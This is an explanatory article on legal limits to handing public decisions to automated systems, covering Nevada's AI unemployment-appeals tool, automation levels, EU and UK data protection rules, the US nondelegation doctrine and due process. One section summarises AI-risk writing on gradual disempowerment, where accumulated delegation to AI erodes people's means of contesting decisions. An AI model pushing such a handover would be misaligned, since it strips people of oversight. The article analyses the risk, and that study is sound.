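# Legal limits on delegating public and high-stakes decisions to automated systems

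## What it means to delegate a decision to a machine, and where law can intervene

Legal limits on automated decisions are rules that restrict how far a government, a company or an army may let a machine decide matters that would otherwise fall to a person. These rules are spread across constitutional law, data protection law, the regulation of AI products and military policy, and a few of the principles behind them are older than the computer. To delegate a decision is to give another body, person or system the power to make a decision that was one's own. Legislatures delegate to agencies and agencies to contractors, and lawyers have long argued over both. Delegation to software is the newest form, and it raises the question of whether each of these limits would still hold if authority moved to machines a little at a time, with the proper official approving each move.

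### One claim for unemployment benefit

When a Nevada worker appeals a refusal of unemployment benefits, a state employee serving as a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and writes a decision within 30 days. The Nevada Independent, in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, described a plan to change the last step. A Google-run tool would review everything from the hearing, check the relevant Nevada laws and issue a ruling, and the referee would sign off. The tool was still some weeks from use on 10 March 2026, according to an Associated Press version of the story published that day, Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

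The state's employment department, DETR, says the tool makes no decisions. "We have to have human review with everything that we do," its director, Christopher Sewell, told the newspaper. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a government technology award, describes software that summarises the file and recommends an outcome while the referee keeps full authority. The entry also lists quicker decisions among the early results, which is odd because the tool had still not gone into use months later. The two accounts differ on an important point, whether the referee weighs a recommendation or signs a finished ruling. In practice, that depends on how a busy referee uses the tool, and the claimant cannot tell from the letter.

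The agency's own time estimates show why there is pressure to shorten the human check. The tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, and the check adds 10 to 30 more. Without the tool, a case takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours, so in the easiest cases the tool saves no time unless the check gets shorter. State senator Skip Daly warned, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

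Suppose the office does get comfortable with the software. At first, the referee reaches a conclusion and the software writes it up. Then the software recommends the conclusion too. A few years later, the ruling goes out after five days unless a referee objects, and later still it goes out with no referee involved. The last two arrangements are hypothetical, since Nevada's plan requires the sign-off. But the claimant's legal position looks much the same throughout, because in each case the agency has ruled on the appeal.

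### Levels of automation

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of delegation to a computer, from full human control to full computer control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints the list to argue against it. The right-hand column of the table below applies each level to a benefit appeal.

| Level | What the computer does | In the appeals office |
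|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person takes every decision and action | The referee reads the file and writes the ruling |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Software lists every outcome the law allows |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software lists the two outcomes that fit the file |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software recommends refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The refusal goes out once the referee signs |
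| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The refusal goes out after five days unless the referee stops it |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards | The refusal goes out and the referee gets a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The referee learns of the refusal only by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Software selects which refusals the referee sees |
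| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The referee has no part in the case |

Lawyers mostly use two categories where engineers use ten levels. In decision support, a system scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides, which covers levels 2 to 4. A fully automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case, as at levels 7 to 10. Levels 5 and 6 are harder to classify. At level 5, a referee who reads the file before signing has received decision support, but one who signs the same form without reading the file has let through a fully automated decision. The problem is worse at level 6, where doing nothing counts as consent.

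A single rating of how automated a system is also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore distinguished types of automation as well as levels, using four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An appeals office could automate the first two almost completely and leave the choice to a referee. But whoever analyses the evidence has a good deal of influence over the choice, and a law that covers only the third stage does not limit that influence.

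Shneiderman thinks the scale leads designers to believe that every gain in automation must reduce human control, and he proposes measuring the two separately. A modern camera automates a great deal, but the photographer still takes the picture. An airbag has to act without human control because there is no time for any. His criticism is fair when the scale is used to guide design, but the scale still has one legal use, which is to show whether the outcome depends on something a person does.

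Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, updated the idea for AI agents, software that takes actions on a user's behalf. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. A legislature can therefore impose the same requirement, and improvements in a system's capability do not settle how much it should do alone. Their definitions allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an approval step guarantees a human approver only if some rule requires one.

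### How a score becomes a decision

Many systems output only a number. For example, a model might use past claims to estimate the probability *p* that a claimant is not entitled to a benefit. This number affects claimants only when somebody sets a threshold and a consequence, such as refusing every claim where *p* is above 0.8.

The threshold for refusing a claim depends on a judgement about which mistakes matter more. Let *p* be the probability that a claimant has no right to the money, *a* the harm of paying someone who has no right to it, and *b* the harm of refusing someone who does. The expected harm is *p* × *a* for paying and (1 − *p*) × *b* for refusing, so refusal does less expected harm only when *p* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). An agency that thinks a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment should refuse above 0.8, and one that thinks they are equally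 bad should refuse above 0.5. An administrator who lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 changes the outcome from payment to refusal for every claimant in between, without reviewing their individual files.

Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers similar cases of automated decision-making (ADM). In *What is ADM?* (2026), an insurer's software reads drivers' social media posts, sorts the drivers into safe and unsafe, and turns the result into a risk score. The score counts as profiling. When the insurer bases the premium on it without meaningful human involvement, the insurer has made an automated decision. In a companion page, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), by contrast, a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept, so its payment system applies a decision that a person already made. The benefit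 threshold resembles both examples. A person chose 0.8, but software concluded that this claimant stands at 0.83. Because that conclusion evaluates the claimant's personal information, the ICO's reasoning would make it the system's decision.

Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the authority, information and competence to change the result, as opposed to a formal sign-off. The ICO's draft adds that the review must come before the decision takes effect and must happen in every case, so spot checks are not enough, and neither is the fact that people designed the system. The ICO's page *What are the ADM safeguards?* reserves "human intervention" for a review that a person can request after an automated decision, whereas *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on the EU's data protection law, uses "intervention" for the involvement that stops a decision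 from being solely automated.

### Delegation, oversight and automation bias

A legislature that gives benefit appeals to an agency delegates the power to decide them. If the agency then passes part of that task to a contractor, it subdelegates, meaning it passes on a power it held only by delegation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may do inside computer systems, takes its notion of delegation from contract law, where one party transfers duties to another, and lists ways to limit it. A delegation can expire on a date, apply only under stated conditions, require the consent of several people, or be passed on only a fixed number of times. Computers can enforce these limits because the limits govern which files and tools an agent can reach. The limits don't improve the agent's judgement about the files it may lawfully open.

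*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which authority, responsibility and accountability all move with the task. Software can take over the task and, in practice, the authority, but not the responsibility or accountability, because nobody can discipline a model or vote it out of office. An official who calls the software a tool is in effect denying that any delegation took place. That claim is correct at level 4 of the scale but hard to defend by level 7.

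Lawmakers usually respond by requiring human oversight, meaning that people must be able to understand, monitor, override or stop a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets out four conditions for such oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues. A referee would need a working means to overrule the software, enough information to judge its output, the freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that fit the role, such as caring more about reaching the right answer than about clearing the docket. Referees can secure few of these conditions alone, because the employer sets the caseload and the training, and the supplier designs the screen.

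Even a well-placed reviewer may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which experimenters have tested in radiologists and other professionals. The EDPS repeats an old puzzle from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in which an employer installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS would have organisations presume that the process is automated and supervise it accordingly, even if a person formally makes the decision.

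*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) gives another reason why even a fully alert official would tend to follow the software. An official who wrongly overrides it takes the whole blame for ignoring an advanced tool, while one who makes the same error by following it can point to the tool's reliability or opacity. The paper compares such officials to Ming emperors, who kept the vermilion brush that approved documents while others wrote the drafts. The analogy does not prove much by itself, but the incentive is easy to recognise. Better training would not remove it, but employers might if they protected officials who gave reasons for an override.

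### Why gradual handover is a hard case

Gradual handover is the passing of decision-making to AI through many lawful steps, none of which transfers much power by itself. In the appeals office, a purchasing officer might buy software that summarises files. A manager then switches on its recommendations. The director, facing a backlog, approves a template with the ruling already written. The budget committee leaves two referee posts vacant, and the remaining referees spend four minutes on each ruling instead of thirty. Each of these people had the authority to do what they did, but the drop in review time was not a legal act, and nobody signed anything to authorise it.

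Courts and regulators mostly deal with events that someone can challenge, such as the passing of a statute, the signing of a contract or the refusal of a claim. A person who wanted to challenge the handover of decisions to a machine would have to pick one event, and each one, taken alone, looks like ordinary office management. The summaries did not hand over any decision, and the template only tidied up a recommendation that the referees were already getting. The transfer becomes visible when one compares the first year with the last, and no official ever decided to make it.

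Some writers on AI risk apply this pattern to whole governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an outcome in which politicians formally decide, but AI systems advise them on what to pass, draft the text and explain what existing law means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the mechanism "accumulated delegation", in which each transfer may be reasonable but the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people contest and revise decisions. It distinguishes dependence and temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people lose any realistic means of regaining their influence. People often delegate and keep the power to change the terms. For the appeals office, the main question would be whether anyone there could still decide an appeal without the software.

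Lawmakers can avoid part of the difficulty of gradual delegation by writing rules that test the present arrangement rather than the act of transfer. A rule that forbids an institution to give its power away may never apply to a slow enough transfer, but a rule that requires a person to judge each claim applies however slowly the office drifted away from that practice. Enforcing the second rule still requires an inspector and an honest record of what the person did when reviewing each claim.

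### The legal instruments and six questions to put to them

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) summarizes the nondelegation doctrine of US constitutional law as requiring Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide any agency to which it gives power. Due process requires US agencies to follow fair procedures when they decide an individual's case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Germany, France, California and Albania each have law on whether a particular decision must remain with a person. The law firm DLA Piper notes that human oversight is one of the EU AI Act's central requirements for high-risk systems, which are those in the categories that carry the Act's strictest duties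 short of a ban. Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

These instruments have little in common in form, and comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. Whom does the rule bind? The appeals agency is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system, while the company that developed the system is its provider. A rule addressed only to legislatures reaches neither of them directly.

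2. Which decisions does it cover? A refusal of benefit has a legal effect on the claimant, and a video recommendation usually has none. The harder cases lie upstream, in a score or a summary that shapes a decision without being one.

3. What must a person do? The duty may be to sign, to review the case, or merely to be able to stop the system. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both EU laws neglect the quality of oversight. A later checklist from the EDPS (2026) would have its formality rise with the risk to the people affected.

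4. What exceptions exist? Consent is a common one, and so is a statute that authorises the automated decision. For a public agency the statutory exception matters most, because the legislature that funds the agency can also write the exception.

5. Who enforces the rule? It may be the claimant in court, a regulator, or only the organisation's own superiors. A claimant who does not know that software wrote the ruling has no reason to complain about it.

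6. Who can relax it? Amending a constitution is slow work, a parliament can replace a statute in one session, and a department can rewrite its own policy. The UK inherited Article 22 from EU law, and its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* substituted new provisions that took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive scheme built on safeguards. A solely automated refusal of benefit that needed an exception on 4 February needed, in most cases, only the safeguards a day later.

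## The US nondelegation doctrine and AI in federal agencies

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving its lawmaking power to anyone else. Congress cannot loosen it by statute, as the UK Parliament did with its rule on automated decisions, because the doctrine comes from the Constitution. But it does little to limit federal agencies' use of AI. The Supreme Court last used it to strike down a statute in 1935, and an agency that already holds its power lawfully can adopt AI without any new delegation from Congress. Rules on delegating to private parties and outside bodies, and on the reasons an agency must give for a regulation, apply more directly to AI.

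### From Article I to the intelligible principle

Article I of the Constitution vests in Congress all the legislative powers it grants. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court's latest full statement of the doctrine, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that this bars Congress from delegating those powers. But Congress has left choices to the executive since its earliest statutes, which let the President write the rules for paying military pensions and let cabinet officers grant patents for inventions they thought useful enough. Courts therefore need a way to distinguish lawful discretion from lawmaking.

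The test courts use for delegations dates from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), in which an importer challenged a tariff statute that let the President adjust import duties to offset the difference between production costs at home and abroad. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, upheld the statute because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the President to follow. In later cases the Court asked whether Congress had made clear both the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Congress must give an agency more guidance for making a rule that affects the whole economy than for defining "country grain elevator".

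The Court found the guidance missing in two 1935 cases about the National Industrial Recovery Act, an early New Deal statute. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, which concerned controls on the petroleum industry, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes objected that Congress had declared no policy and set no standard. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, the Court struck down the provision behind a "Live Poultry Code" for people who raised, sold and slaughtered chickens. Trade groups drafted such codes and the President approved them, but his approval was not enough because the statute gave him almost no standards for judging them.

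*The Myth of the Nondelegation Doctrine*, a 2017 article by Whittington and Iuliano, finds that courts rarely enforced the doctrine even before the New Deal. Law students usually learn that it was strong until then and collapsed afterwards. Whittington and Iuliano examined every federal and state challenge they could identify from before 1940, more than 2,000 cases, and found that judges often declared that legislative power could not be delegated but rarely blocked a delegation. The count covers only laws that somebody challenged, and legislators may have avoided drafting statutes they expected courts to strike down. Still, there was probably never a stricter doctrine that courts could bring back to keep power away from machines.

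*Gundy v. United States* (2019) was the closest the modern Court has come to replacing the test. Congress had let the Attorney General decide how a sex-offender registration law applied to people convicted before it passed. Four justices upheld the provision by reading it narrowly, as an instruction to register those people as soon as feasible. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the Court's approach if a majority were willing. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, dissented and argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself, leaving the executive to fill in details or find the facts that bring a rule into force.

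Gorsuch's test would distinguish between uses of AI that the intelligible principle test treats alike. Using a model to measure whether a bridge has corroded past a limit set by Congress is fact-finding, while using one to choose the limit is much closer to making policy.

### The 2025 ruling and what followed

Six years later the Court heard a case that could have changed the test. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications carriers to fund affordable service for rural areas, low-income consumers, schools and rural hospitals. Each quarter the FCC divides the programme's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue. If the result is 25%, a carrier expecting $100 million in revenue pays $25 million. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the charge was a tax, and that a tax statute needs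 a fixed rate, a cap or something similar.

The Supreme Court rejected the challenge by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Kagan explained that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor, because an agency that raised twice what it needed would be collecting too much. She also thought a numerical limit was a poor measure of control, since a statute that let the FCC take any amount up to $5 trillion would satisfy the challengers while leaving the agency free to do almost anything. Gorsuch again dissented, this time with Justices Clarence Thomas and Alito. Chief Justice John Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, was in the majority.

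Kagan also rejected an argument that matters when an agency hands decisions to automated systems gradually. The Fifth Circuit, whose decision was under review, had held that two delegations could add up to a violation even if each was lawful by itself. In its view, Congress had given the FCC a great deal of room, and the FCC had then relied on a private company for its figures. Kagan answered that the limits on delegating to agencies and to private parties guard against different things, so coming close to breaking both is not a violation. She distinguished a 2010 case in which two layers of job protection had both weakened the President's power to remove the same officials. Someone challenging ten small, lawful steps towards automation would therefore do best to show that all ten weakened the same thing, such as a particular official's control over the result. Even then, the Court might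 not extend the 2010 precedent beyond the removal of officials.

In the following term, the Supreme Court decided a large dispute over executive power without setting a new nondelegation test. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, concerned tariffs that the President had imposed under an emergency-powers statute. *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Venable, reports a 6–3 holding that the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. The holding interprets only that statute. The justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine, a presumption that Congress does not leave matters of great economic and political significance to the executive unless it clearly says so.

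In separate opinions, Thomas, dissenting, would exempt power over external affairs from nondelegation limits, while Gorsuch found no such division in Article I. The magazine Reason (2026) sided with Gorsuch. Clarke (2026), in a commentary on Gorsuch's views, called him the Court's biggest sceptic of broad delegations and noted how seldom statutes fail the current test. Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*, reported that on 22 June the justices declined, without explanation, to hear a nondelegation challenge to the way the Environmental Protection Agency divides up allowances for refrigerant chemicals, a refusal that sets no precedent.

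According to The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026), the Court also expanded presidential control over independent agencies that term. A year earlier, in his concurrence in the FCC case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh had defended broad delegations of power to executive agencies on the ground that their officials answer to an elected President. His argument assumes that the officials use that power themselves.

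### Why the doctrine reaches software only indirectly

In each of these cases, the challengers objected to the power Congress had delegated. If the statute contains an intelligible principle, the delegation is lawful, and the doctrine does not restrict whether agency staff reach a decision with a calculator, a consultant or a language model. An agency's use of software also does not make the statute vaguer. The doctrine covers only federal statutes, so it does not apply to the Nevada appeals tool, although state constitutions have their own versions.

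Congress could raise the nondelegation question directly by naming the software in a statute, for example by providing that a pollution limit shall be whatever a certain model computes. The outcome would be hard to predict, because Taft's 1928 formula requires a principle to which the "person or body" with the power must conform, and it is unclear whether a model is either. But Congress has little reason to write such a law when an agency can achieve the same result with a procurement contract.

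### Private parties and outside bodies

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) summarizes the doctrine as a ban on giving private actors governmental authority without supervision. The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and their mine workers negotiate wages and hours that would also bind smaller producers. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because those given the power had business interests opposed to those of the people bound by it.

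Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld the replacement scheme. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The companies still did much of the work, but under the commission's authority.

In the FCC case, the Court applied the same distinction to the Universal Service Administrative Company, the private non-profit that estimates the programme's costs. The challengers said that the FCC rubber-stamped its figures. Kagan replied that the rate of approval is legally irrelevant because the company's recommendations cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". She added that a low rate of changes might be innocent, since the company shares its projections informally before submitting them and works within rules that leave it little to decide. In a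 separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine should exist as an independent rule.

Appeals courts have since divided over how much supervision is enough. Congress created a private authority, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to regulate doping and safety in thoroughbred racing. The Fifth Circuit found the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional because it can investigate, fine and sue without the FTC's prior approval, and its penalties take effect at once unless an official pauses them. The court reasoned that later review came too late because a racehorse owner might settle before reaching it. The Sixth Circuit upheld the same statute against a challenge to the whole scheme because officials can review every sanction and the FTC could write rules requiring the authority to get its permission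 first. The Congressional Research Service listed petitions to the Supreme Court from both cases as pending on 8 September 2026.

The limits on subdelegation apply when an agency hands decisions to public bodies as well as private ones. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, considered such a case. Congress had required the FCC to decide which parts of the established telephone networks competitors could lease, and the FCC had left a large part of that decision to state utility commissions. The court held that an agency may usually delegate work to its own staff, but may not delegate decisions to an outside body unless Congress has authorised it. The judges reasoned that delegating to outsiders blurs the line of responsibility and that outsiders may not share the agency's national outlook.

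The D.C. Circuit's 2004 ruling allowed agencies to obtain facts and advice from outsiders, provided that they made the final decision themselves. The court added that an agency could not rubber-stamp an outsider's decision and call it advice. That warning is in tension with Kagan's answer in 2025. A challenger could argue that the warning survives because the D.C. Circuit was interpreting a statute, while the Supreme Court was deciding a constitutional claim. But a lower court would hesitate to question an approval that the Supreme Court had said it need not examine.

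### Is a vendor's model an outside decision-maker?

If a federal agency used a commercial language model to recommend regulatory limits, a court would first have to decide who, if anyone, received power. The model has no legal personality, so the obvious candidate is the company that trains and updates it. To classify a corporation as part of the government, courts have looked at whether Congress created it by statute for governmental purposes and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors, as with the passenger railway Amtrak. A software vendor meets none of these conditions, so the company is almost certainly private.

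It is harder to say whether the vendor decides anything. The features that reassured the Court about the Universal Service company serve as a rough checklist, applied to an ordinary commercial model in the right-hand column below.

| Source of control | Universal Service company | Vendor's language model |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The FCC appoints them | Shareholders or founders do |
| Budget | The FCC approves it | The agency controls only what it pays |
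| Unclear rules | Staff must ask the FCC | The model may answer anyway unless instructions prevent it |
| Review | Anyone aggrieved can ask the FCC to look afresh | The agency has to provide this itself |
| Legal effect | None until the FCC approves | None, if an official must approve |

The vendor does badly on the first four rows, but the last one is probably decisive. *Sunshine Anthracite* and the FCC ruling both treat an outsider's work as advice when a public official must adopt it, and an official who signs a model's draft has adopted it. An arrangement in which the output takes effect automatically and staff can only reverse it later would be much harder to defend, especially in the Fifth Circuit. On the ten-level scale of automation, that weaker position begins around level 6, where the machine acts unless someone vetoes it in time. Under the FCC's rules, a published contribution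 rate counts as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days, which looks like level 6. Kagan accepted this because the agency had reviewed the figures before publication.

Conflicts of interest could change the analysis. The objection in *Carter Coal* was that some firms were writing the rules for their competitors. If an agency used one AI company's model to draft safety requirements for the whole AI industry, smaller developers could raise the same objection. A court would want to know how closely officials had examined the draft, and the developers would still have to overcome the fact that the agency had formally adopted the requirements.

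### The argument from the objective function

*Regulating by Robot* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, is the best-known defence of automated government under these doctrines. Coglianese and Lehr pointed out that machine learning needs an objective function, a mathematical statement that people write to specify what the system should maximise or minimise. An agency that uses such a system must therefore state its goal more exactly than Congress usually does, and the Supreme Court has upheld statutes with goals as vague as setting "fair and equitable" prices. Coglianese and Lehr also thought delegation to private parties was a poor analogy, since an algorithm has no business interests of its own to favour.

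The argument gives good reason to think that officials who write the objective have kept the policy choice for themselves, which is what matters for subdelegation. It is weaker on the intelligible principle, which has to come from Congress. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court held that an agency cannot repair an unlawful delegation by adopting a narrower reading of its own powers. An agency's equation cannot repair one either. A standard can also be exact without constraining anyone, as the $5 trillion example shows.

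The premise is also weaker now. Coglianese and Lehr wrote about systems that an agency trains for a stated purpose, such as predicting which factories will break a rule. Companies train general language models first to predict text and then to produce answers that people or other models rate highly. An agency that adopts one contributes only a written instruction. An instruction such as "Propose a limit that protects the public" is no more precise than the statute, and the official who typed it may not have decided how much money a given gain in safety is worth.

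Ryan Calo and Danielle Keats Citron raised a different objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). The usual justification for giving agencies power is that they have expertise, can respond to new circumstances and can exercise judgement in ways that a legislature cannot. Calo and Citron argued that an agency gives up these qualities when it passes its judgement to software its own staff cannot explain. They drew partly on disputes over automated benefits, where due process law governs the individual's claim. They favoured technology that adds to an agency's abilities over technology that replaces them.

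The objection that an agency has let its expertise decay would not win a nondelegation case today, since no court strikes down a statute on that ground. It is more useful as advice to legislators about when to take power back. Defenders of automation can answer that if a model predicts train derailments better than the staff do, refusing to use it wastes expertise. That reply supports using the model for prediction, but it doesn't settle who should decide what to do with the predictions.

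### A worked example: the temperature at which a train must stop

If Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to set the wheel-bearing temperature at which a freight train must stop, at the level "requisite to protect public safety", the statute would be vague but almost certainly constitutional. In *Whitman* the Court upheld similar wording for air-quality standards and read "requisite" to mean neither lower nor higher than necessary.

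The department trains a model on past sensor readings and accidents. For each possible threshold *T*, the model estimates the number of needless stops, *N*(*T*), and the number of derailments the rule would fail to prevent, *M*(*T*). It then selects the threshold that minimises *s* × *N*(*T*) + *d* × *M*(*T*), where *s* is the cost of a needless stop and *d* the cost of a derailment. The table uses invented figures, with *s* at $20,000.

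| Threshold above air temperature | Needless stops a year | Derailments not prevented | Total cost if *d* is $10m | Total cost if *d* is $60m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60°C | 4,000 | 1 | $90m | $140m |
| 80°C | 1,500 | 2 | $50m | $150m |
| 100°C | 500 | 5 | $60m | $310m |

The model selects 80°C if a derailment is priced at $10 million and 60°C if it is priced at $60 million, and the selection changes when the price, *d*, passes $50 million. Someone has to choose that price because it can't be derived from the data, and the same is true of the threshold for refusing a benefit claim.

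None of the delegation rules would help a railway or a trackside resident much, because Congress supplied a principle, the department built the system, and the Secretary signed the result. The argument from the objective function is partly right, since somebody had to set a value for *d*. But that person might have been a junior analyst, or a contractor who left the software's default in place, and the Secretary might never have heard of it. Caputo would allow AI to propose technical thresholds under clear guidance while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result. That helps only if the accountable person knows that the value placed on a derailment was a choice.

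The department is most vulnerable to a legal challenge over the explanation it must publish. Its proposal must give the public a fair chance to comment, and in *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp.* (1977) an appeals court faulted a regulator for withholding the scientific data behind its rule. A safety group could obtain the model's assumptions, object to the $10 million figure and sue if the department ignored the objection. If the department had instead asked a language model for a threshold and a justification, there might be no value of *d* for the group to find.

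### Drafting and repealing rules with AI

In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk. The presentation proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, with software drafting the documents and lawyers editing them.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini model. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. One employee recalled that the sample document it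 produced seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

It is unclear how far the plan extends. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. But four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to do the same at other agencies, and one thought the department's talk of leading the way was mostly marketing. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so it has fewer people to check what the software produces.

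The nondelegation doctrine would barely constrain any of this, because the department's authority comes from existing statutes and an official signs each rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is a more serious limit, because it allows courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the same department's decision to drop a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice, whether it is adopting or repealing a rule. The department had failed to explain why it had not required airbags.

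*State Farm* is a particular problem for mass repeal because an agency needs a defensible reason for removing each regulation, even if a model can find thousands that look out of date. If a draft cites a study that does not exist or overlooks a serious objection from the public, a challenger can point to the error in court. The agency cannot replace a bad explanation with a better one once the lawsuit begins, because judges assess the reasons it gave when it acted. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that producing a lot of words does not amount to a high-quality government decision.

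The duty to give reasons also has gaps, because language models are very good at writing text that reads like reasons. As Caputo notes, agencies are supposed to give the true grounds for a decision, not a plausible story invented afterwards. An official who takes a number from a model and then asks the model to justify it has broken that rule, but a challenger would struggle to prove it, since courts seldom let litigants question officials about how they reached a decision. If the official checks the justification, agrees with it and adopts it, most judges would probably see nothing wrong.

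Courts also review only the rules that someone challenges. Buying the software, training staff to rely on it and leaving lawyers' posts vacant are not usually final actions that a person can challenge under the Act. Zerzan told his colleagues that the department was "flooding the zone" with rules, each of which would need its own plaintiff with an injury to show and money for lawyers. Judicial review can catch a badly reasoned rule, whoever or whatever drafted it, but it is unlikely to stop a department that uses AI to write careful explanations and has an official approve them quickly.

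## US court rulings on automated benefits, teacher ratings and sentencing scores

Due process gives a person whom the government is about to harm a right to know why and a chance to answer. The Fifth Amendment applies it to federal agencies and the Fourteenth to the states, so it covers the Nevada appeals office, which the nondelegation doctrine does not reach. People are also more likely to sue over a due process violation than over a badly reasoned rule on wheel bearings, because a worker who has lost a tax refund has an injury and a strong reason to complain. US law has no general counterpart to the European right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, and American courts have mostly accepted the software and focused on the procedure around it.

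### Notice, a hearing and the balance of interests

A benefit counts as property under the Constitution if a statute entitles the person to receive it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a family's welfare payments without first giving notice of the reasons and holding a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. The justices worried that people wrongly cut off would have nothing to live on while they waited for a correction.

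Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court required less of officials ending disability benefits than it had for welfare. It ruled that they could stop George Eldridge's benefits after reviewing his medical file, without first holding a hearing. The Court told judges to weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake (and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that likelihood), and what the extra safeguard would cost the government. It reasoned that disability recipients were less likely than welfare recipients to be destitute, that doctors' reports suited a decision on paper, and that Eldridge could have a full hearing later.

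This test does not cover who or what makes the decision, so an agency could satisfy it with a fully automated refusal if the notice were clear and a hearing came soon enough. *Goldberg* did assume a human decision-maker, which a claimant might point out, but in 1970 nobody was proposing anything else. The Court's stated concern was to keep officials from reviewing their own decisions, and an agency could argue that software would not be reviewing its own earlier decision. The claimant's better argument is that a hearing is worth little unless the decision-maker can be persuaded by something the form did not ask about.

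### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began work in 2011 on software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, opened to claimants in October 2013, according to the federal appeals court's account in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023). The trial court in the case, the Eastern District of Michigan, described a continuous process in which the software flagged a discrepancy, generated a questionnaire, used logic trees (fixed if-then rules) to determine whether the claimant had committed fraud, and then started collecting the money.

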